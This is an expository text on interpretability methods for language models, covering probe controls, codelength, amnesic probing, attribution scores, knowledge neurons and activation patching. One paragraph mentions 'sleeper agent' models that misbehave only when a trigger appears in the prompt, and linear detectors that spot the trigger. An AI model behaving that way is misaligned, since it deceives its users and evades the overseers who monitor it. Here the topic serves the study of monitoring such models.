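Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks don't quite meet their aim of being learnable only by the probe itself. They compared ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a trained prefix, a sequence of vectors placed before the text to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. The prefix reached 94.3% accuracy on real tags and 74.5% on random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 19.8, which by this measure makes it a worse probe than a linear one, at 40.8.

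They then repeated the test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Accuracy on the control task's random tags fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prefix and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe, so it depends on the model as well as the probe. A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations make it easy to identify the word, and training apparently makes this easier. A good representation can therefore raise control accuracy and lower selectivity.

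A probe's reliance on word identity also complicates comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on it more. If so, the first layer's small lead is weak evidence about which layer better represents parts of speech.

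Li and colleagues address this problem by testing real tags on the random network. The prefix reached 13.1% accuracy, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8%. This suggests that the prefix learns less by itself than the probe does. The baseline has a weakness, though, because a prefix has to work through the model's layers, and random layers may prevent it from learning. Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations, with control accuracy as an estimate of how much memorising the probe and the activations together allow.

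### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

Selectivity also changes with the probe's size and how it is trained. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that depends less on these choices. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and who must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so an accurate probe makes the message short. But the receiver doesn't start with the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

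In the online version of the measure, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. With $K$ possible labels, each label in the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits, the price of an even guess. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. If the blocks are $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_S$, and $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first, the total length is

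$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{m=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_m} -\log_2 q_m(y_j \mid x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is an activation, $y_j$ is its label, and $q_m$ is the probability given by a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_m$. A probe that needs many examples to become accurate gets a long code, even if it ends up with high accuracy. A second version counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

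Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a large MLP with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-independent vector for each word.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / random tags | Online code in kilobits: real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so its selectivity was negative. This is possible because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on the sentence. The real tags still had a much shorter code, because they follow regularities that a probe can learn from a small share of the data. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

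Codelength therefore corrects for accuracy that depends on a large probe or a lot of training data, but it doesn't identify the regularity that made the code short. If Swedish-sounding names predict that someone was born in Sweden, a probe that detects only how a name sounds will also shorten the code for birthplaces.

### How much does the model add to the words?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising powerful probes at all. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

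$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The mutual information between an activation and a property is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces the entropy $H$, or uncertainty in bits, of the property. Any probe gives a lower bound on this reduction, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view we should always use the best probe we can train, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activation encoding it. Pimentel and colleagues add that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selecting probes for selectivity favours those that memorise badly. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since it is part of knowing a language.

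However, Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their own definition. Two different sentences almost never produce the same activations, so one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, and we would learn from a perfect probe only about English, not about the model. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a property. They don't define ease of extraction, but codelength is one attempt to measure it.

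They also replace control tasks with control functions. Instead of changing the labels, a control function $c$ strips information out of the activation, for example by keeping only which word it belongs to. The gain is the information that this removes:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

The stripped version was fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. Multilingual BERT's activations revealed more about parts of speech than fastText's vectors in only five of the eleven languages tested. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, which fastText reduced to 0.39 and BERT to 0.23. In Turkish, BERT seemed to do worse than fastText, which is impossible in theory, so the result must come from imperfect probes. Even for grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT's gain was at most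 12%. A tagging probe can evidently reach high accuracy with little help from what BERT computes about the sentence.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control, changing the labels and changing the representations, are equivalent ways of choosing a probe as long as the control is random. FastText vectors don't seem to meet that condition, because they carry real information about words, so a comparison with word vectors still tells us something that random labels don't.

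Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies even more strongly to facts. The word "Ireland" already determines that the capital is Dublin, so in terms of mutual information, the input contains the answer before the model processes it. A later layer can only make the answer easier to extract. The most useful sign that it has done so is that a probe trained without Ireland can still read "Dublin" from the activation at "Ireland".

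### Controls for a probe that reads facts

A fact probe should therefore be tested on subjects that are not in its training set. All sentences about Ireland, however they are worded, have to go in the same set, because a split by sentence would let the probe memorise Ireland's label. When the data are split by subject, giving each subject a random label is no longer an informative control. No probe can predict an arbitrary label for an unseen subject, so control accuracy will be near chance for any probe.

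Capitals are hard to test this way because an ordinary classifier can't output "Dublin" if no training example had that label. One solution is to choose relations in which many subjects share an answer, such as country of birth. Another is to train a linear map from the activation to the model's own vector for the answer token, and to count the probe as right if the vector for "Dublin" is the closest to the map's output. This second method also lets us test answers left out of training. If a map trained on Paris and Madrid also finds Dublin, it can't be relying on a separate pattern learned for each city. If it doesn't find Dublin, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may encode different answers in different ways.

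Even when a probe is tested on held-out subjects, they can share cues with the subjects it was trained on. A probe for country of birth could learn that certain names sound Swedish, the same cue that led Llama 2 to answer "Sweden" for invented people in Saynova and colleagues' experiments. We can measure much of this effect by training the same kind of probe on only the input embeddings, the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. This baseline needs all of the subject's tokens, because a probe on a later layer could otherwise do better just because that layer has combined the pieces of a surname. If the two probes do equally well, the later layer hasn't made the fact any easier to read. The fact could still be in the model, since the embeddings are also trained and may contain some facts themselves. We can also apply the probe to invented people with similar names. If it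 predicts "Sweden" for them as often as for real Swedes, it is relying on the name.

A third shortcut is to learn which answers are most common, which can be controlled for by shuffling the labels within each relation. Suppose a data set contains 500 people labelled with their country of birth, 300 of them born in the United States, and another 500 labelled with their native language, 250 of them English speakers. A probe that detects only which relation the prompt is about, and then predicts the most common answer for that relation, is right 55% of the time. If we shuffle all 1,000 labels together and train a new probe, its best strategy is to predict "United States" every time, which is right 30% of the time. The original probe then appears to have a selectivity of 25 points, although it uses no information about any individual person. If we shuffle within each relation instead, the control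 probe also reaches 55% and the selectivity is zero. Differently worded prompts about the same person should share a shuffled label, as they shared the real one.

For a contextual fact, the experimenter can remove many of these shortcuts when writing the prompts. If each prompt assigns Poland a random capital, the probe can't predict the answer from the name "Poland" or from how often each answer appears. The probe should read an activation at a position other than the stated capital, because the input embedding there already identifies the answer.

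A probe that passes these tests shows that the fact is accessible at that point in the model, but the component there may carry the fact without storing it. Probing the residual stream just before and just after an MLP can show whether "Dublin" first becomes readable at that MLP for held-out subjects.

### Matching the control to the shortcut

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) shows how to design a control for a suspected shortcut. Language models often answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Mehrafarin and Konstas took activations from such chains and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise, and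 trained linear probes to predict the label from the activation alone.

They repeated this for 25 tasks and kept all activations from a question on the same side of each split. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering activation above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

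Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by reading how far along the chain an activation is. Random labels for each word, as in Hewitt and Liang's control, would not test this. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead used two controls based on position. The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks the link between each label and its activation.

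| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can recognise positions to some extent. The within-position control bears more directly on the main result. It shows that position alone raises a probe's score from 0.5 to about 0.55, far short of 0.84. All 50 probes (25 tasks in two models) beat this control. Qwen's probe for a task about judging causes beat it by only 0.04, but that probe hardly worked in the first place.

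Shuffling labels within a position mixes the labels of different questions, so a probe that detects easy questions, whose activations tend to succeed anywhere in the chain, would also beat this control. Mehrafarin and Konstas could test for this by shuffling the labels within each question or calculating the AUROC for each question separately. Shuffling within a relation causes the same problem for fact probes. It preserves how often each answer occurs but destroys any link between names and answers, so the input-embedding baseline is still necessary.

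### Readable does not mean used

Even if the fact is in the activation, the model may not use it. This doesn't matter for monitoring, which only requires the information to be readable. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector told prompts with the trigger from those without it with an AUROC above 0.99. But a probe's success isn't enough evidence that the model relies on the information to produce its behaviour. Barez and colleagues list such claims among the improper uses of probing, along with concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent.

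Ravichander and colleagues (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) cite this finding in *Amnesic Probing*, where they also removed a property from BERT's activations and checked whether BERT still predicted words correctly.

They first trained a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads it along a direction $w$, subtracting the activation's component in that direction makes the probe useless:

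$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Another probe may still find the property along other directions, so they trained a new one on the result, removed what it had found, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the commonest label. Because removing any direction can do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. These are some of the results for BERT's last layer:

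| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could read the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing, but removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT appears to use it. Removing grammatical relations cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 7%, but this deleted 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with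 the effect of removal, although six is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which makes prediction easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing part-of-speech information still lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Removing information about where phrases start still had little effect at the last layer, but it had somewhat more effect in the middle layers. BERT may therefore have used this information before the last layer.

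A second control tests whether the procedure removed too much information. Elazar and colleagues gave the true label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the step that predicts words. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure must have removed other information there. The procedure can also remove too little, because it deletes only what a linear probe can find. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover most of it.

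Applying this method to facts would also require testing the model on unrelated questions with the same kind of answer. The directions that predict a person's country of birth may also make country names likely in general. Removing them would then worsen the answer about birthplace even if the activation contained nothing about the person. If answers to unrelated questions about countries get worse by just as much, the removal has made country names less likely overall, and the probe's success is no evidence that the model was using the fact.

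## What should an attribution score be compared with?

A probe shows what a classifier can read from an activation, while an attribution score estimates how much a component contributed to the model's output. Information that the model doesn't use should therefore not raise the score. A contribution is always the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the component had behaved differently. What a high score means depends largely on which alternative behavior the researcher chooses, and the most common choice leaves the answer prior in the score.

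### Direct logit attribution

The simplest score, direct logit attribution, is the one that Chughtai and colleagues used to find their relation heads. It takes the vector $c$ that a component adds to the stream at the last token and projects it onto $u_w$, the model's vector for a candidate answer $w$:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_w(c) = c \cdot u_w.$$

The method is cheap, and its implicit alternative is a component that adds nothing at all.

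A score based on the increase in a word's logit can be high even if the word becomes little more likely. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, by Yu and Ananiadou, gives an example with four words whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first word has a probability of 3%. A neuron that adds (3, 1, 1, 1) to the logits raises it to 20%, and so does a neuron that adds (6, 4, 4, 4), although the second gets twice the score. Yu and Ananiadou therefore score a neuron by the change in log probability, $\log p(w \mid x+v) - \log p(w \mid x)$, where $v$ is the neuron's output and $x$ is the residual stream just before the MLP adds to it.

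One paper compared its attribution score with seven others in GPT2-large and Llama-7B by setting the ten MLP neurons ranked highest by each score to zero. Zeroing the neurons chosen by its own score caused the largest drop in the right answer's probability. The score corrects for neurons that raise every word equally, but a neuron that raises every capital city still scores well when the answer is "Dublin". The test couldn't detect this because it measured the effect only on the right answer, not on other capitals.

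Direct logit attribution can also give a high score to a component whose output is unrelated to the prompt. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found such a head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the head seems to favour "bottom" over "top". When they fed the head 300 random samples of unrelated text instead, its score stayed about the same, while the scores of four other high-scoring heads changed drastically under the same test.

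One attention head's output happens to point towards "bottom", but heads two layers later remove about 91% of that output from the residual stream. Direct logit attribution still counts the removed output because it ignores what later components do. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different right answers and adding activation patching, which also measures indirect effects.

### Integrated gradients

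The gradient of the output with respect to an activation includes effects through later layers, but only for very small changes to the activation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

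Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a reference $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For a model with output $F$, the score of the $i$th input is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, one approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at 20 to 300 points. The scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Integrated gradients therefore divides the difference between two outputs among the inputs, and that difference depends on the choice of reference $x'$.

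Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would happen without that cause. They recommend a reference that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Researchers who apply their method to neurons use activations instead of inputs, and often choose zero as the reference. It's less clear that zero counts as an absence for a neuron, because if the neuron is active in every question about capitals, it is never at zero when the model answers one.

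### One neuron, three scores

Suppose that a model completes "The capital of Ireland is". Neuron A responds to questions about capitals, and neuron B responds to mentions of Ireland. In this prompt A has an activation of 3.0 and adds 0.8 to the logit of "Dublin" per unit of activation. B has an activation of 1.5 and adds 1.0 per unit. (All these numbers are invented.) If the neurons affect the logit only directly, and we hold the normalisation fixed, the gradient is constant. Integrated gradients then reduces to the change in activation times the effect per unit:

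| Reference activation | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (3.0 − 0) × 0.8 = 2.40 | (1.5 − 0) × 1.0 = 1.50 |
| Average over ordinary text | (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 2.00 | (1.5 − 0.1) × 1.0 = 1.40 |
| Same question about Spain | (3.0 − 2.9) × 0.8 = 0.08 | (1.5 − 0.1) × 1.0 = 1.40 |

If the reference is zero, the score measures everything the neuron adds to "Dublin", which is its direct logit attribution. Using the neuron's average over ordinary text instead removes what it adds in any context. But neuron A is much more active in questions about capitals than in ordinary text, so most of its score remains. Only the question about Spain has the same form and a different subject, so using it as the reference removes what A adds to "Dublin" for both countries, which is A's share of the answer prior.

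Comparing with one other country only begins to remove the prior, because that country may be unrepresentative. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" for any English-speaking country would keep its score when compared with Spain but lose it when compared with Australia. Using many other countries is safer. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that scores calculated with many random references add up to the output minus the average output over those references. If the references are the same question about other countries, the total is the logit of "Dublin" for Ireland minus its average logit for the others. An average can therefore be a good reference if it is taken over prompts of the same form.

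Such matched prompts are often hard to construct for real text. When Arora and colleagues searched for neurons involved in grammar, they first used pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", with one as the reference for the other. They then repeated the search with zero as the reference, which avoids the need for pairs. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the model as linear around an input and needs only one gradient calculation. RelP found smaller sets of neurons that reproduced the model's behaviour. However, it also multiplies a gradient by the distance from a reference, so a more accurate gradient doesn't settle which reference to use.

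### How Dai and colleagues found knowledge neurons

The best-known storage claims about single neurons rest on integrated gradients with a reference of zero. Dai and colleagues studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, and gave it sentences with a blank in place of the answer. If $\bar{w}_i$ is the actual activation of neuron $i$ at the blank, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when that neuron is set to $w$, the score is

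$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w}_i)\, d\alpha = P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0).$$

The second equality follows because only one activation varies. As defined, the score is exactly how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were silent. (Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 points.)

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" used 27,738 facts, with about nine wordings of each. For each wording, the researchers kept the neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the top neuron. They expected some of these to carry grammatical or lexical information instead of the fact, and assumed that such neurons would differ between wordings. So they kept only neurons that appeared for more than 70% of a fact's wordings, then adjusted this threshold in steps of five percentage points until facts of the same relation had between two and five neurons on average.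 The average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore reflects this target and isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

Their main comparison set came from the same procedure, but with a neuron's activation as its score:

| | Attribution score | Activation as score |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
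| Probability of right answer when activations are set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Probability of right answer when activations are doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

Neurons chosen by attribution score clearly influence the answer more than neurons chosen by activation. But the formula above shows that testing them by zeroing their activations partly repeats the selection. Dai and colleagues picked neurons that each lower the right answer's probability when removed, then found that removing them together also lowers it. Highly active neurons are a weak comparison because they weren't selected for their effect on the answer.

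Dai and colleagues found that two facts with the same relation share about 30% of their neurons, and these shared neurons could easily be promoting every answer of the right type. When they edited individual facts, they kept only neurons shared by fewer than 10% of facts with the same relation. This removes neurons that serve the whole relation, but it can leave neurons that promote one particular answer. Two people chosen at random usually have different birthplaces, so a neuron that promotes "London" for any subject would rarely appear for both of them. Comparing people born in the same city would have tested for such neurons.

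Dai and colleagues also checked which texts activate the neurons. Average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, 0.019 on texts that mentioned the subject but weren't chosen to include the answer, and −0.018 on random texts. But they blanked out the answer in the first group and random words in the second, so a neuron that responds whenever the missing word is a city would produce the same pattern. In their example for Ireland, the neurons responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and weakly to a sentence calling Dublin Ireland's most iconic destination. This makes it less likely that they respond whenever the answer is "Dublin", but they could still respond to any question about capitals.

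Dai and colleagues also edited random neurons for comparison, which barely changed the model's answers. Random neurons mostly have little effect on anything, so this comparison doesn't rule out that the high-scoring neurons are important for facts in general. This gap matters because in Balogh's later replication in GPT-2 Small, the top neurons overlapped heavily between unrelated facts.

### The same procedure finds grammar

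Using different wordings of a question doesn't necessarily filter out grammatical neurons. Every wording of a question about Ireland's capital requires the name of a city, so neurons that promote city names can pass the filter. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same procedure and thresholds to search BERT for neurons associated with the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun, which isn't a fact about any subject.

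The search identified the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". It identified another for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Silencing the first neuron also lowered the probability of "several" and "both", which the search had not used, and of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but isn't a plural word itself. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammatical number was about as localised as facts were. Yet silencing the neurons changed the model's preferred word in at most 5.2% of cases.

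Niu and colleagues' experiment shows that a component can pass the whole procedure by promoting a class of words, with no link to a particular subject. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use rather than knowledge, but the experiment doesn't quite show this, since a search for neurons that affect grammar should find them.

### Testing the scores on planted text

For ordinary facts, nobody knows which neurons a perfect localisation method would find. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this by choosing the neurons themselves. They took models trained on older text and 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each definition, they trained only the output vectors of a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons until the model could reproduce it. They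 then measured how many of those neurons each localisation method recovered.

All five methods did far better than chance. The best, Hard Concrete, trains an adjustable mask on every neuron so that the model still recites the text with as few neurons as possible. With 0.1% of neurons planted and 0.5% selected, it recovered over 80% of the planted neurons in three of four models, compared with 0.5% for random selection. Integrated gradients did clearly worse.

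Chang and colleagues also tested passages that models had memorised in ordinary training. Here they silenced the selected neurons and measured how much less accurately the model recited the target passage and other memorised passages. These are the results for GPT2-XL with 0.5% of the neurons in each layer silenced, in percentage points:

| Method | Target passage | Other passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
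| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | 52.3 |
| Slimming (also from network pruning) | −57.8 | −6.4 | 51.4 |
| Zero-Out (removes one neuron at a time) | −46.1 | −4.8 | 41.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | 37.4 |
| Size of activation | −29.5 | −4.7 | 24.8 |
| Random neurons | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Zero-Out didn't rank first even though it directly measures the effect of removing each neuron. The effects of removing single neurons evidently don't predict the effect of removing many together, which probably explains why methods that mask many neurons at once do better.

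The average effect on other passages is small, but the effect on related passages is larger. Silencing the neurons for one postal address also damaged recall of other addresses, and there was similar overlap between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are too imprecise or the model really uses the same neurons for related passages. In either case, an average over unrelated passages makes the neurons look more specific than they are. Even the average effect was larger in Pythia-6.9B, where Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 57.7 points on the target and 14.7 points on other passages.

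Silencing about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers of GPT2-XL did more damage to the target than silencing the same number in any single layer except one of the lowest. Silencing neurons in that layer damaged all the passages, but a researcher who looked only at the target would have taken it for the best storage site.

The planted-text test may penalize a method for missing neurons that do nothing, because training may not have used all of the chosen neurons. The test also relies on the model reciting a passage, which differs from knowing a fact because a model that knows a fact should be able to express it in many ways.

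### Do different wordings select the same neurons?

If a few neurons store a fact, we should find roughly the same ones however we word the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They searched for neurons separately for each wording of a fact, then calculated a consistency score:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons selected for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons selected for any wording}}.$$

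In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts fell below the consistency threshold under all three search methods tested. This percentage depends on the threshold, so the consistency scores are more informative. With Dai and colleagues' method, combining the averages for facts above and below the threshold gives an overall consistency of about 13% in GPT-2, 11% in LLaMA2-7b and 5% in LLaMA3-8b. Even the facts classed as consistent in LLaMA3-8b averaged only 16%.

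Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the selected neurons. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on the wording used to find the neurons but only 0.04 on other wordings. Zeroing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, roughly doubling its perplexity.

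They propose that the neurons are tied to the particular wording of a query, and that attention selects which ones to use. They call this the query localisation assumption. In support, they found that weakening the strongest attention scores made the neurons for the current wording less active, while the activity of neurons for other wordings hardly changed.

The scores may mostly pick up neurons that respond to the wording. All three search methods are versions of integrated gradients, so their agreement is weak evidence against this. Comparing different facts in the same wording would help test it. If "Ireland's capital is" and "Spain's capital is" share more neurons than two wordings of the question about Ireland do, the neurons respond to the wording. The sets that Elhelo and colleagues found worked on new rewordings, though not in new question formats, so part of the inconsistency may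 come from searching with one wording at a time.

### Choosing the comparison sets

Before claiming that a component stores the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital, a researcher needs to make at least four comparisons, calculating the score in the same way and with the same kind of reference each time.

| Comparison set | Example | Expected if the component holds the fact | Main rival it rules out |
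|---|---|---|---|
| Random components matched on layer, type and general importance | Neurons in the same layer that matter equally for ordinary text | They contribute much less to "Dublin" | Generic importance |
| Other facts with the same answer | "James Joyce was born in" | Low score | It promotes "Dublin" for any subject |
| Other facts about the same subject | "The currency of Ireland is the" | Low score | It signals that the subject is Ireland |
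| Paraphrases | "Ireland's capital city is" | High score | It responds to one wording |

To match neurons on general importance, we can silence each one on ordinary text, measure how much the model's prediction error rises, and pair neurons with similar increases. Suppose that silencing five selected neurons lowers the probability of "Dublin" by 30%, while silencing five random neurons barely changes it. If silencing five matched neurons lowers it by 25%, most of the selected neurons' effect is generic. It's better to draw many matched sets than one, and count how often a matched set lowers the probability at least as much as the selected set does. If a neuron is by far the most important in its layer, it has no match, and the case for storage has to rest on the comparisons between facts.

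For other facts about Ireland, it helps to calculate one score for the correct answer and another for "Dublin". In the question about currency, a component that signals the subject will raise "euro", but a subject head like the ones Chughtai and colleagues found may instead keep raising "Dublin", which is wrong there. The comparison with other facts that have the same answer can be too strict for a single neuron that several facts share, like the "John" neuron, so we should also apply that comparison to the whole set of neurons that supposedly holds the fact.

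These comparisons don't show whether a component stores the fact or passes it on. Yu and Ananiadou found that the MLP neurons that add most directly to an answer are in late layers. These neurons are activated mainly by attention components, which are themselves activated mainly by MLP neurons in earlier layers. A late neuron that received a signal specific to Ireland and its capital could pass all four comparisons, even if an earlier layer had made the link to Dublin.

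## What do patching and ablation show, and which comparisons do they need?

Patching and ablation change a component's behavior and measure the result, which an attribution score only estimates. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with something uninformative. Both can show that a component affects the answer, but how to interpret the effect depends on what replaces the original activation and how we measure the change.

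### Three runs and a score

Suppose we want to know which components make a model complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin". Activation patching takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes this prompt and we save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a prompt that lacks the fact, such as "The capital of Spain is".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but we overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

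Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compare the runs by their logit differences (LD), here the logit of "Dublin" minus that of "Madrid":

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the logit difference is 5 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run, the score is 3/9, or about 0.33. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

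Patching detects only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend trying several corrupted prompts, since each one reveals something different:

| Corrupted prompt | Components that patching can detect |
|---|---|
| "The capital of Spain is" | Those that depend on the country |
| "The currency of Ireland is" | Those that depend on the relation |
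| "La capitale de l'Irlande est" | Those that depend on the language |

Claiming that a component stores a fact requires an effect in both comparisons. A component that raises "Dublin" equally for every country fails the first, because its activation is the same in the Ireland and Spain prompts and copying it from one to the other changes nothing. A component that only signals that the subject is Ireland passes the first comparison but fails the second.

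### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues based their claims about middle-layer MLPs on causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens rather than by substituting another subject. They used noise with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. They then restored clean activations one place at a time and measured the probability of the right answer.

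Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

A further test restored the stream at one layer while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This is better evidence for storage than the peak itself, because it suggests that the stream needs the middle MLPs to add something before it can support the answer, and no longer needs them afterwards. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such transition. But the MLPs might be adding a clearer representation of the subject rather than the fact itself, and later layers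 might use that representation to find the answer.

### Sufficient and necessary are not the same as storing

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the answer in that setting. Ablating them, or replacing them with corrupted activations in a clean run, tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In this circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination promotes "Prize".

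Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so both are necessary. If we start from two random words and restore only the head, "Prize" does not return, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron does bring back "Prize". By contrast, when two components can each produce the answer alone, restoring either one works and removing just one does no harm.

Restoring a component's activation also restores everything that earlier layers contributed to it. For example, restoring the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer always recovers the answer, but it doesn't show where the fact came from. A component that carries the fact without storing it can therefore be sufficient for the answer, and it can also be necessary. The embedding of "Ireland" can be necessary too, because it identifies the country the question is about.

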